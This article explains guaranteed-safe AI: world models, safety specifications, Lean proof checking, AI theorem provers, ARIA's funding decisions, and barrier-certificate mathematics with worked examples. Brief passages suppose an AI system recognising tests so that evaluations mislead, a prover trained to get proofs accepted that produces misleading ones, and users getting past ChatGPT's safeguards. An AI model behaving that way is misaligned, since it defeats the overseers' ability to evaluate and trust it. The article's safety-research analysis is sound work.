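# Proving safety claims about world models: the mathematics required, its coverage in Lean's Mathlib, and the record of automated provers

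## Guaranteed-safe AI, proof assistants and automated provers: the background

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which developers provide a quantitative guarantee about an AI system's behaviour, ideally a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and defined it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's environment evolves and responds to the system's actions. A safety specification states mathematically which behaviours of the modelled world are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that establishes to what extent the system meets the specification in the model. One of the paper's examples is AI-controlled screening of DNA synthesis. The specification requires the system to reject sequences useful for making pathogens, the world model relates molecular structure to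 disease, and the verifier must show that the risk from any approved sequence stays below a fixed bound.

Their argument for proof starts with the limits of testing. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, cannot show that they have found them all. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Test results also apply to deployment only if the deployment inputs resemble the test inputs, which would not hold if the system could recognize a test.

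### A guarantee relative to a model

The formal definition starts with a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and observation. This set contains every distribution the modeller cannot rule out, so the model can represent uncertainty whose odds nobody knows, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. If the modeller knows the odds, the set needs only one distribution. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, for example the probability that the system never enters a forbidden state during its first thousand steps. The verifier computes or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result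 falls in a permitted range.

This definition is relative to the model m, so even a flawless proof guarantees nothing about the world if m is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how model error weakens the guarantee. If m is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the policy meets its specification over n steps of m, then one should believe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the policy meets it in reality. With ε at one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000 steps.

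One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a model good enough for planning could be a large neural network that nobody can inspect. They also concede a possible trade-off between accuracy and interpretability where the model has to cover human behaviour. For such cases, they suggest letting the model allow a whole class of human behaviours and requiring safety under each of them, which keeps the model readable but makes the theorem harder to prove.

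Verifiers also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues rank them from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee), through various forms of testing, to level 9 (a sound upper bound on the probability of failure). A formal proof that the failure probability is zero in the model also counts as level 9. Level 10 also requires that humans can read and check the proof themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this unnecessary for formal proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof of any length.

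Finding the proof takes the most labour. Guarantees this strong require a great deal of highly specialized work even for simple properties of software, and the paper proposes using AI systems to do it. It outlines a prover that would train only on mathematics and computer science and interact only with a proof checker, so it would learn little about the outside world that it could misuse. The framework therefore depends on automated provers being able to prove the statements that the guarantee requires, called proof obligations. For physical systems, these are largely lemmas about differential equations, reachable states and probability.

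### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of the proofs. Lean is one of several; others include Isabelle/HOL and Rocq. Lean's reference manual dates the project to 2013, when Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research. Here is a small theorem with its proof:

```lean
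theorem stays_nonpositive (B : ℕ → ℝ) (hstart : B 0 ≤ 0)
    (hstep : ∀ n, B (n + 1) ≤ B n) (n : ℕ) : B n ≤ 0 := by
  induction n with | zero => exact hstart | succ k ih => exact le_trans (hstep k) ih
```

The first two lines are the formal statement. B assigns a real number to each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on. The hypothesis `hstart` is that B is at most zero at step 0, and `hstep` is that B never increases from one step to the next. The conclusion, after the last single colon, is that B is at most zero at every step n. If positive values of B stand for danger, this is a toy safety argument. The system starts safe and no step brings it closer to danger, so it stays safe.

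The third line is the formal proof. The command `induction` splits the problem into two goals. For step zero, `hstart` proves the claim. For step k + 1, the proof may assume the claim at step k, named `ih`. The library lemma `le_trans` then combines B(k + 1) ≤ B(k) with B(k) ≤ 0 to give B(k + 1) ≤ 0.

Commands such as `induction` and `exact` are tactics, programs that build pieces of a proof. Tactics can be elaborate and can have bugs. According to Lean's manual, these bugs do not threaten soundness, because each tactic has to produce a term in Lean's core logic, and a minimal program called the Lean kernel checks that term. As long as the kernel is correct, a faulty tactic cannot make Lean accept a false statement as a theorem. The core logic is also simple enough for other people to write independent checkers.

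The same arrangement works when a language model writes the proof. In their lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call Lean a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics because a small trusted program checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust their source.

When the Lean kernel accepts a proof, it establishes that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It does not establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant, and Lean's manual makes the value of the check conditional on that match. The toy theorem, for example, covers only discrete time steps, so an engineer could prove it correctly and learn nothing about what a continuously moving vehicle does between two steps. Incomplete proofs are easier to catch because the standard check flags `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. The manual also separates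 honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones, in which the prover actively tries to mislead and additional checks may be needed. Proofs from a prover trained under strong pressure to get them accepted arguably belong in the malicious category, whether or not the prover intends to mislead.

Most people who prove theorems in Lean import Mathlib, the main community library of formalized mathematics. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems about 135,000 definitions, noting that software generated many of these, and 770 contributors. Twenty-eight maintainers decide what goes in. Mathlib is deliberately a single library, so that its treatment of probability, for example, uses the same real numbers and integrals as its treatment of geometry.

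Much formalized mathematics is outside Mathlib. Rothgang lists separate projects that build on Mathlib, including one on Brownian motion and stochastic integrals, and an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. A prover can use a theorem from one of these projects only if someone installs the project, and the project's definitions may not have gone through the expert review that Mathlib requires. When a safety proof needs a theorem that Mathlib lacks, the prover has to prove it as part of the safety proof, and someone has to write any missing definitions before anyone can state the safety claim.

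### How language models write Lean proofs

Neural language models were first used for theorem proving in GPT-f, according to *LAMP* (2026). GPT-f generated single proof steps in Metamath, another proof assistant, while a search algorithm chose which partial proof to extend next. Step-by-step provers for Lean work in a similar way. *LeanDojo-v2* (2026) describes the search as a graph in which each node is a state of the remaining goals and each edge is a tactic that leads to a new state. The proof is complete when no goals remain. In whole-proof generation, the model instead writes the entire proof at once, and Lean accepts or rejects it.

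Agentic proving uses the compiler's error messages, which whole-proof generation ignores, to find the lines where a rejected proof failed. The model writes a full proof, reads the errors, searches Mathlib for lemmas it needs, revises and tries again. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes leading provers in these terms. Some also break the problem into parts. When a direct attempt fails, Hilbert, one of the systems the paper covers, falls back on a verified proof sketch and proves the gaps in it as separate subgoals.

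In *Goedel-Architect* (2026), the model has one tool that compiles Lean code and another that searches Mathlib. Its instructions are to settle on a plan early and to rely on the compiler more than on search, on the grounds that Mathlib will not contain the solution itself, so searching for the exact bound in the goal would waste a turn. When the model submits a proof, the system keeps only the proof body and recompiles it under the original theorem statement, so the model cannot succeed by proving something easier.

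The models come in two broad types. A specialized prover is a language model trained mainly to write formal proofs. A recent example is *OProver* (2026), trained on about 1.77 million Lean statements and 6.86 million compiler-verified proofs, as well as records of failed attempts and their repairs. A general model, such as GPT-5, learned Lean along with many other subjects. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) uses one of each, on the premise that the general model is better at understanding context and the specialized one at Lean's syntax and common proof patterns. *LAMP* also cites related work in which specialized provers are less effective in unfamiliar domains. This would be a handicap for safety proofs, because a world model of a particular power grid or vehicle has its own definitions, which no prover has been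 trained on.

Researchers usually report a prover's results as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves. The measure suits Lean because the compiler can identify a correct proof with little computation, whereas someone given k medical diagnoses would still have to find out which was right. A large k can make a weak prover look strong, though. If each attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a prover with a 5% chance per attempt has about an 81% chance over 32 attempts. Agents' scores are even harder to compare, because what one team counts as a single attempt may include many rounds of compiling and repair, and two pass@32 scores can therefore represent very different amounts of computation.

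Published scores come mainly from two collections of problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F contains formal statements of problems from high-school competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and of exercises from high-school and undergraduate courses. PutnamBench contains formalized problems from the William Lowell Putnam Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada.

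### ARIA's bet on general models

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has already committed money based on a view of how good provers will become. Its programme on guaranteed-safe AI has a budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple designed the programme. The original plan had three technical areas: tools for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to develop AI systems that could use these tools; and applications.

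ARIA dropped the main phase of the machine-learning work shortly before applications for it were due to close, and published its reasons on 28 November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable than at the outset, "because we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, and the chief executive agreed.

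In version 2.0 of the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann, who had by then taken over from Dalrymple as director, wrote that the programme had moved £18m to the tools because of the pace of frontier AI. The programme also changed its aim, for a separate reason. The original thesis was written in the hope of an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Such an agreement now looked less likely to come in time, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient.

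ARIA based the decision on indirect evidence. Dalrymple cited the last four or five frontier models, each of which had exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Ammann's thesis links to METR's figures and to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Neither measure isolates the ability to prove theorems about physical systems. ARIA inferred that ability from a general trend, and the inference may well be right but is uncertain.

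ARIA's own demonstrations will test only part of that bet in the near term. ARIA also cancelled the planned second phase of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the priority. Proofs about a firewall mostly concern programs that move in discrete steps, and they use little of the calculus and probability that a proof about a power grid would need. Ammann still wants the tooling to handle the harder case of continuous state spaces and random dynamics, and names barrier functions and supermartingales (random processes whose expected next value is never above the current one) among the kinds of evidence it should support. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists an active team under Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham that works on supermartingales. Ammann's thesis leaves open how quickly AI-assisted verification can spread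 from cybersecurity to other engineering.

Moving the £18m made sense if the main shortage is of formal theory and infrastructure, and general models will be able to write the proofs once these exist. It would look like a mistake if general models kept failing to prove such lemmas even when given the right definitions and theorems, because a dedicated machine-learning team could have worked on that problem.

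## How one safety claim becomes a list of lemmas

A heater keeps the water in a tank near a set temperature, and a sensor measures the deviation x at regular intervals. At the next measurement, the deviation is x′ = 0.9x + w. The disturbance w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.01, so its typical size is about 0.1. States with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. The safety claim is that a tank starting at x = 0 has a probability below 0.001 of reaching an unsafe state within 10 steps.

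Simulations could support this claim but not prove it. A proof can use a certificate, here the function V(x) = exp(9.5x²). V equals 1 at x = 0 and is at least exp(9.5), about 13,360, on every unsafe state. One step multiplies its expected value by 10/9, so ten steps multiply it by about 2.87. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within ten steps is therefore at most about 2.87/13,360, or 0.00021.

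### The lemmas behind the tank claim

Before Lean accepts the claim as a theorem, someone has to prove each of these lemmas or find it in Mathlib:

1. The rule x′ = 0.9x + w defines a Markov kernel. For each x it gives a probability distribution over next states, and this distribution varies measurably with x (roughly, regularly enough for the integrals in the later lemmas to make sense). The lemma depends on a definition of the Gaussian distribution and on the measurability of addition and multiplication.
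2. Applying the kernel ten times from x = 0 gives a single probability distribution over whole temperature histories. This depends on a theorem about composing kernels. A claim with no time limit would need a stronger result, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which handles infinitely many steps.
3. "|x| ≥ 1 at some step up to 10" is an event to which this distribution assigns a probability. This depends on the measurability of the absolute value and of finite unions of events.
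4. Suppose a measurable function V is never negative and is at least L > 0 on every unsafe state, and suppose one step from any safe state multiplies its expected value by at most c, where c ≥ 1. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most cⁿ·V(x₀)/L, where x₀ is the starting state. This depends on conditional expectation, on the theory of supermartingales and on a maximal inequality, which bounds the chance that such a process ever exceeds a given level.
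5. The function exp(9.5x²) is measurable, never negative, and at least exp(9.5) wherever |x| ≥ 1. This depends on basic properties of the exponential function.
6. For every x, the expected value of V(0.9x + w) is (10/9)·V(x). This depends on a Gaussian integral and on a proof that the integral is finite. The second part matters, because with 50 in place of 9.5 the expected value would be infinite.
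7. (10/9)¹⁰/exp(9.5) is below 0.001. This depends on a lower bound for the number e, and e > 2.5 is enough.

A short final argument substitutes c = 10/9, n = 10 and L = exp(9.5) into the general theorem. A textbook would probably print only the integral and the final number and leave the measurability to the reader, but Lean requires a proof of the measurability as well.

### Six kinds of proof obligation

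The tank's lemmas show four kinds of things: that the model is well defined, that the soundness theorem holds, that the certificate meets its conditions, and that the numbers are small enough. Larger systems often need two more kinds of lemma. If engineers verify a simplified model, they have to relate it to the detailed one, and if the control loop contains a neural network, they also need lemmas about the network.

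| Obligation | Mathematics it needs | Proved once or for every system |
|---|---|---|
| The model is well defined | Measure theory and Markov kernels for random models; existence and uniqueness of solutions for differential equations | General theorems once; their hypotheses for every model |
| Soundness theorem | Calculus along trajectories; for random models, conditional expectation, supermartingales and maximal inequalities | Once per kind of certificate and class of model |
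| Certificate conditions | Inequalities that hold at every state in a region, often involving derivatives or integrals | For every system, and again after a change to the model or controller |
| Numerical bounds | Rigorous bounds on exponentials, roots and trigonometric functions; interval arithmetic | Methods once; the numbers for every system |
| A simpler model over-approximates a detailed one | Relations between the states of two models; distances between probability distributions | The theorem that safety carries over once; the relation for every pair of models |
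| Bounds on a neural network in the loop | Interval and linear bounds passed from layer to layer; rounding error | The rule for each type of layer once; the bounds for every network, and again after retraining |

Engineers usually take well-definedness for granted, but without it a safety claim can be proved and still guarantee nothing. For example, the differential equation dx/dt = x² with x = 1 at time 0 has the solution 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1. No solution exists on the whole interval from 0 to 2, so the statement "every solution on that interval stays below 5" is true, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

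A soundness theorem can be reused across systems, so each new system requires proving only its certificate conditions. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) separates proof rules, which state what a function must satisfy for a property to follow, from the certificates that satisfy those rules on a given model. For the tank, the soundness theorem is the general bound cⁿ·V(x₀)/L, which would apply unchanged to a chemical reactor or a battery modelled in discrete steps. The Gaussian integral is specific to this tank, and a heater with a different coefficient would need a new calculation.

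Each type of property needs its own soundness theorem. In Abate's catalogue of supermartingale rules, bounds on the probability of entering an unsafe state use maximal inequalities, while proofs that a system eventually reaches a target use supermartingale convergence theorems. Proofs that a system reaches a target while avoiding unsafe states need both. Most of these theorems establish only that a valid certificate proves the property, so failing to find a certificate does not show that the property is false. Abate describes completeness theorems, which guarantee that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, as newer and less explored.

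Computers can do much of the search for certificates. In the method Abate describes, a learner trains a neural network on sampled states until it appears to meet the conditions. An SMT solver then searches the whole domain for a state that violates them and returns any counterexample to the learner. If the solver establishes that no violation exists, the certificate is valid. A Lean proof would still need either a solver record that Lean can check or a separate proof of the same inequalities. Abate also cites work that handles larger systems by replacing the SMT solver with statistical guarantees drawn from the training samples. These guarantees do not give certainty over all states.

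Numerical bounds are difficult because Lean cannot accept a calculator's output as proof. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, and explains that Lean's built-in floating-point numbers are opaque to the Lean kernel. A program can print exp(9.5) to many digits, but this gives the kernel no fact about that number to use in a proof. TorchLean can call an external library for rigorous bounds on such functions, but then the guarantee also depends on the library. The tank example avoids the problem because it needs only a crude bound on e. A certificate with hundreds of coefficients and a small safety margin would need tighter bounds.

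### Replacing a detailed model with a simpler one

A detailed model of the tank might track the water temperature at every point. A proof about the single number x applies to that model only if the simpler model allows for everything the detailed one can do. Dalrymple and colleagues use a definition of sound abstraction in which the modeller relates each detailed state to one or more simplified states. The modeller then has to prove the lemma that every possible move of the detailed model has a counterpart in the simplified one.

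An exact match is often impossible, so Abate also describes abstractions with a measured error. The verifier can tighten the specification to allow for the error, or add the error to the simpler model as uncertainty. If the two tank models never differ by more than 0.05, it is enough to prove that the simpler one stays below 0.95. The same certificate then bounds the probability of failure by about 0.00054, still under the required 0.001.

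Over-approximation also covers parameters that aren't known exactly. The certificate exp(9.5x²) works for every coefficient between −0.9 and 0.9 and every variance up to 0.01, even if these change from step to step, so one proof covers a set of tanks, including ones that cool unpredictably. The mathematics is slightly harder because the expected value of V must satisfy an inequality for every allowed coefficient and variance, and the way they are chosen must be measurable for the probabilities to be defined.

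### Neural networks inside the loop

Suppose a neural network u now controls the heater, so that x′ = x + u(x) + w. If someone proves |x + u(x)| ≤ 0.9|x| for every safe x, the old certificate still gives the old bound. This inequality involves only the network, but it must hold for infinitely many inputs. It also requires u(0) to be exactly 0, so even a tiny error near zero can break it. A practical proof would allow a small error there and accept a weaker bound.

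TorchLean handles such obligations by propagating bounds through the network. Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input and computes a range for each later value. These ranges can be wider than necessary. For example, suppose a network computes relu(x) + relu(−x), where relu returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2, even though the sum equals |x| and never exceeds 1. Another method, CROWN, keeps track of how values depend on the input by bounding each term with a straight line. Here the upper lines are (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, so the upper bound on the sum is 1.

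Interval propagation is proved sound layer by layer. If each layer's rule produces a range containing every value the layer can output, the same holds for the whole network by induction. For tighter bounds, TorchLean lets an external program search for a certificate and has Lean check it. George and colleagues give the intended theorem: if the checker accepts a certificate for a network and a property, the network has the property. As with the tank, one general theorem covers every network, but each network needs its own check.

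On 30 test problems about small networks that classify handwritten digits, interval propagation in Lean verified none and CROWN in Lean verified 6. An external CROWN variant with optimized parameters found bounds good enough for 13, but George and colleagues count those as verified only after the Lean checker has replayed them. The Lean program computed its 6 results with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the Lean kernel cannot reason about, so they depend on trusting that arithmetic.

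Exact treatment of rounding is possible but slow. George and colleagues also timed one stage of their workflow for a neural controller with a Lyapunov function. That stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean's bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long. The proofs do not cover code that runs on graphics processors, so its agreement with the formal model is an assumption that engineers can test but TorchLean does not prove.

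### The models and certificates ARIA wants covered

ARIA's plans indicate how much this list of obligations may have to cover. In the second version of the Safeguarded AI thesis, Ammann asks for a common mathematical basis for expressing and combining many kinds of model, including differential equations, Markov processes, Petri nets and hybrid automata, which mix continuous motion with switches between modes. State spaces need not be finite, discrete or even finite-dimensional. They only have to be σ-compact, meaning that countably many compact pieces cover the space. Ordinary n-dimensional space is σ-compact, but the space of all temperature profiles along a pipe may or may not be, depending on how the modeller defines closeness between profiles.

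The dynamics may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic, meaning that the model lists possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Ammann wants both ordinary probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and puts imprecise probabilities at the far end of the programme's range of applications. An imprecise model of the tank might specify only that the variance of w is between 0.005 and 0.01. A specification may also bound the probability of harm relative to what would have happened had the system done nothing, which requires a proof about two versions of the world at once.

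The thesis lists several kinds of certificates, including barrier functions, abstract interpretation (which includes interval propagation), branch-and-bound, and proof records that SMT solvers produce in the Alethe and LFSC formats. It also lists neural certificates, such as reach-avoid supermartingales and control barrier functions. Ammann values certificates because checking one takes far less work than finding it.

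That saves work only if the soundness theorems are available. Barrier functions need different theorems for differential equations and for random processes, and hybrid systems need a further argument about what happens at each switch. Imprecise probabilities require versions that hold for every distribution in a set. Covering ARIA's whole list would therefore take many soundness theorems, one for each useful pairing of certificate and model class, and someone would first have to formalize the definitions behind each theorem correctly.

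### Whether the model fits the world

None of the lemmas concerns an actual tank. The kernel in the first lemma assumes that each disturbance is independent of the earlier ones. In an actual tank, a valve could stick, so that w takes one random value and keeps it for all ten steps. Each disturbance on its own would still have a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.01, and the Lean proof would still be correct, but the probability of reaching an unsafe state would be about 12%, more than a hundred times the limit in the claim.

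Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this gap makes the approach fail for the threats that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, so proofs apply only to rough approximations of the world and only over short periods. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that its onboard software was free of certain faults. The tool did not cover the physical landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software.

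Dickson's objection is strongest for biology. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data are also missing. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same point about biological modelling in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He welcomes formally verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

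Part of this criticism is aimed at stronger guarantees than advocates propose. Dickson describes advocates as seeking guarantees of a 0% failure rate, but Martinez Suñe replied that a specification may set an acceptable probability of harm, as the tank claim does. A commenter on the essay also objects that Dickson attacks a harder task than the one proposed. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A proof that a machine rejects every sequence on a list needs no model of the human body, though it gives no protection against pathogens missing from the list. Dickson's objection still applies to the paper's more ambitious example, a bound on the risk from any sequence.

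Conservative modelling is the main reply to the complaint that models are inaccurate. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them. A conservative model only has to include what the tank will do among the possibilities, not predict it. For heaters, vehicles and power converters, engineers can often measure parameters and add margins. People are much harder to cover. A commenter on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. A model in which people may respond to a chatbot in any way is sound, but we can prove almost nothing about manipulation from it.

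Dalrymple and colleagues also propose monitoring the system while it runs and handing control to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. The backup is needed because switching off is not always safe. A moving car, for example, still needs a controller. In the tank, a monitor could compute x′ − 0.9x after each step. If the valve were stuck, this value would be the same every time, which almost never happens with independent disturbances. The monitor could detect a stuck valve within three steps, and the chance that the tank has become unsafe by then is about 0.02%.

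Shorter guarantees depend even less on the model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. The tank certificate gives a new ten-step guarantee whenever the measured deviation is at most 0.4, so the operator could renew the guarantee every ten steps and switch to the backup if the deviation is larger.

A safety guarantee holds only if the model matches reality, and the monitor checks whether it does. Another critic in the discussion of Ammann's reply overlooked this in calling monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, monitoring helps only if a mismatch becomes visible while the backup can still act. A tank, like many control systems, drifts over several steps, but a laboratory that has released a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer may learn of the error too late to reverse it.

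## Differential equations and barrier certificates

The tank moved in discrete steps, one per measurement. A vehicle or a chemical reactor moves continuously, and engineers usually model it with a differential equation ẋ = f(x). Here x is the state, a point in n-dimensional space, and f gives the state's rate of change ẋ. A weight on a spring with friction is a small example:

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂

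The weight's displacement is x₁ and its velocity is x₂. Its state (x₁, x₂) starts in the disc of radius 1/2 around (0, 0), and the unsafe states form the disc of radius 1/2 around (2, 0). The safety claim is that the state never enters the second disc.

A solution on a time interval is a function x(t) whose derivative equals f(x(t)) at every time in the interval. The spring has an explicit solution formula, but most nonlinear equations do not, and a barrier certificate can prove safety without one. The certificate is a continuously differentiable function B with B ≤ 0 on initial states and B > 0 on unsafe states, plus a condition on how B changes as the system moves. By the chain rule, B(x(t)) changes at the rate Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x)·f(x), the Lie derivative of B. This rate depends only on the current state, so an engineer can check its sign with algebra.

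For the spring, take B = x₁² + x₂² − 1. On the initial disc, B is at most 1/4 − 1 = −3/4. Every unsafe state is at least 1.5 from the origin, so B is at least 1.25 there. The Lie derivative is 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂(−x₁ − x₂) = −2x₂², which is never positive.

### Two soundness theorems

The simpler theorem assumes that Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 at every state. Its proof is short:

1. Take any solution x(t) that starts in an initial state, and let b(t) = B(x(t)). Then b(0) ≤ 0.
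2. By the chain rule, b′(t) = Ḃ(x(t)) ≤ 0 at every time.
3. By the mean value theorem, b(t) − b(0) equals t times b′ at some time between 0 and t, so b(t) ≤ b(0) ≤ 0.
4. B is positive on unsafe states, so x(t) is not unsafe.

This theorem applies to the spring and completes the safety proof.

The other theorem assumes only that Ḃ(x) < 0 at the states where B(x) = 0. Elsewhere B may rise or fall. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, a collection of 100 test systems, use this condition for continuous time and credit the theorem to Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004). The proof is by contradiction:

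1. Take a solution from an initial state, with b(t) = B(x(t)) as before, and suppose b(t₁) > 0 at some time t₁.
2. Let s be the last time before t₁ at which b is at most zero. It exists because b is continuous and b(0) ≤ 0.
3. Since b is positive between s and t₁, continuity gives b(s) = 0.
4. By assumption b′(s) = Ḃ(x(s)) < 0, so b is negative just after s. But s was the last time at which b was not positive.

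The strict condition on the boundary has no direct counterpart in discrete time, because one step can take the state from B < 0 to B > 0 without landing on B = 0. For discrete systems, Taheri and colleagues therefore require that no step from any state increase B.

The spring's certificate fails the strict condition because, on the circle B = 0, its derivative −2x₂² is zero at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the weight is momentarily at rest. A prover limited to the strict theorem would reject this B, although B does prove the system safe.

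A different function, B = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² − 1, passes both tests and is therefore a valid certificate. Its Lie derivative is −(x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂²), which equals −1 wherever B = 0. B is at most −0.625 on the initial disc and at least 0.125 on the unsafe disc.

The second certificate is also more robust. Suppose an unmodelled force ε acts on the weight, so that ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + ε. For the first certificate, Ḃ becomes −2x₂² + 2εx₂, which is positive for every x₂ between 0 and ε if ε is positive, so even an arbitrarily small force violates its condition. For the second, Ḃ on the boundary becomes −1 + ε(x₁ + 2x₂), and |x₁ + 2x₂| is at most 2 there. The strict condition therefore holds for any force of magnitude less than 1/2, even one that varies over time. A strict condition makes B harder to choose, but it can leave a margin for errors in the world model.

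### An unsound condition in the literature

It is not sufficient for safety to require only Ḃ(x) ≤ 0 where B(x) = 0, which combines the weaker parts of the two theorems' conditions. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) incorrectly states that this is sufficient. A counterexample is the one-dimensional system ẋ = 1 with initial state −1, unsafe states x ≥ 1, and B(x) = x³. B is negative at −1 and positive on the unsafe states. Its Lie derivative is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, the only state where B = 0. All the conditions hold, but the solution x(t) = t − 1 is unsafe from time 2 onwards.

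The last step of the strict proof fails here because b′(s) is zero at the crossing rather than negative, and a function with zero slope at a point can still increase after it.

Peruffo and colleagues search for B with the loop of neural-network training and SMT solving that Abate describes. Their solver searches the boundary for states with Ḃ > 0. This example has none, so the method would certify an unsafe system. Their training rewards negative derivatives in a belt around B = 0, so the certificates they found may well satisfy the strict condition. Checking this would only require the solver to search for Ḃ ≥ 0 instead. Two of these researchers later used the strict condition in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models via Certificate Synthesis* (Edwards, Peruffo and Abate, 2023).

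This is a good reason to formalize soundness theorems as well as check certificates. An SMT solver checks whether B meets its conditions, but that check can't show that the conditions themselves are wrong. Anyone trying to prove the non-strict statement in Lean would get stuck at the crossing.

By a classical theorem of Nagumo, the non-strict condition is sufficient if ∇B is nonzero wherever B = 0 and f is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state f changes by at most a constant times the change in x. Neither assumption can be dropped. B = x³ violates the first because its gradient is zero at the crossing. The system ẋ = 2√|x| violates the second because it is continuous but not Lipschitz at 0. With B = x, the gradient is 1 and Ḃ = 0 at x = 0, yet while one solution from 0 stays there forever, another, x(t) = t², leaves and reaches 1 at time 1. Peruffo and colleagues assume only that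 f is continuous.

The strict condition can also exclude safe systems. Edwards and colleagues write that certificates of their kind "are known to exist for any system which is safe", but this cannot hold without further assumptions. If the spring has no friction, so that ẋ₂ = −x₁, every trajectory circles the origin at a fixed distance and the system remains safe. If some B satisfied the strict condition, a trajectory through a state with B = 0 would move to B < 0 and could never return to that state, yet every trajectory here returns to its starting point. B would therefore have no zeros, which is impossible for a continuous function that is at most zero on one disc and positive on the other. The function x₁² + x₂² − 1 still works with the first theorem, since its derivative along every trajectory is zero. A library for safety proofs should therefore contain both theorems.

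### Safety claims when no solution exists

In Lean, a safety definition for ẋ = f(x) can look like this, where `E` is the state space:

```lean
def Safe (f : E → E) (X₀ Xu : Set E) : Prop :=
  ∀ (x : ℝ → E) (T : ℝ), x 0 ∈ X₀ →
    (∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, HasDerivWithinAt x (f (x t)) (Set.Icc 0 T) t) →
    ∀ t ∈ Set.Icc 0 T, x t ∉ Xu
```

`Set.Icc 0 T` is the interval from 0 to T, including both ends. The third line is the assumption that x solves the equation on that interval, and the last line is the conclusion that x never enters the unsafe set `Xu`.

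The definition covers *every* solution, and both soundness proofs start from a given solution, so they do not need a theorem that solutions exist. They also do not need f to be continuous.

The drawback is that a system with no solutions satisfies every such claim. The earlier example ẋ = x² had this problem on the interval from 0 to 2, because its solution from x = 1 lasts only until time 1. The definition above avoids the problem in this case because T can be any number. For T = 0.9, the solution exists and reaches 10, so the claim that x stays below 5 is correctly false. The definition still guarantees nothing after a solution ends.

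Letting T vary doesn't always help. Consider an idealized thermostat that controls water temperature with a switching rule of a kind engineers often write. The temperature deviation rises at rate 1 when it is below 0 and falls at rate 1 when it is 0 or above. Starting at exactly 0, the deviation would have to fall at once, but below 0 it can only rise, so no function satisfies the equation for any positive length of time. One could then prove in Lean that the water never boils, or that the deviation never leaves 0, but both theorems would be worthless because there is no solution for them to describe.

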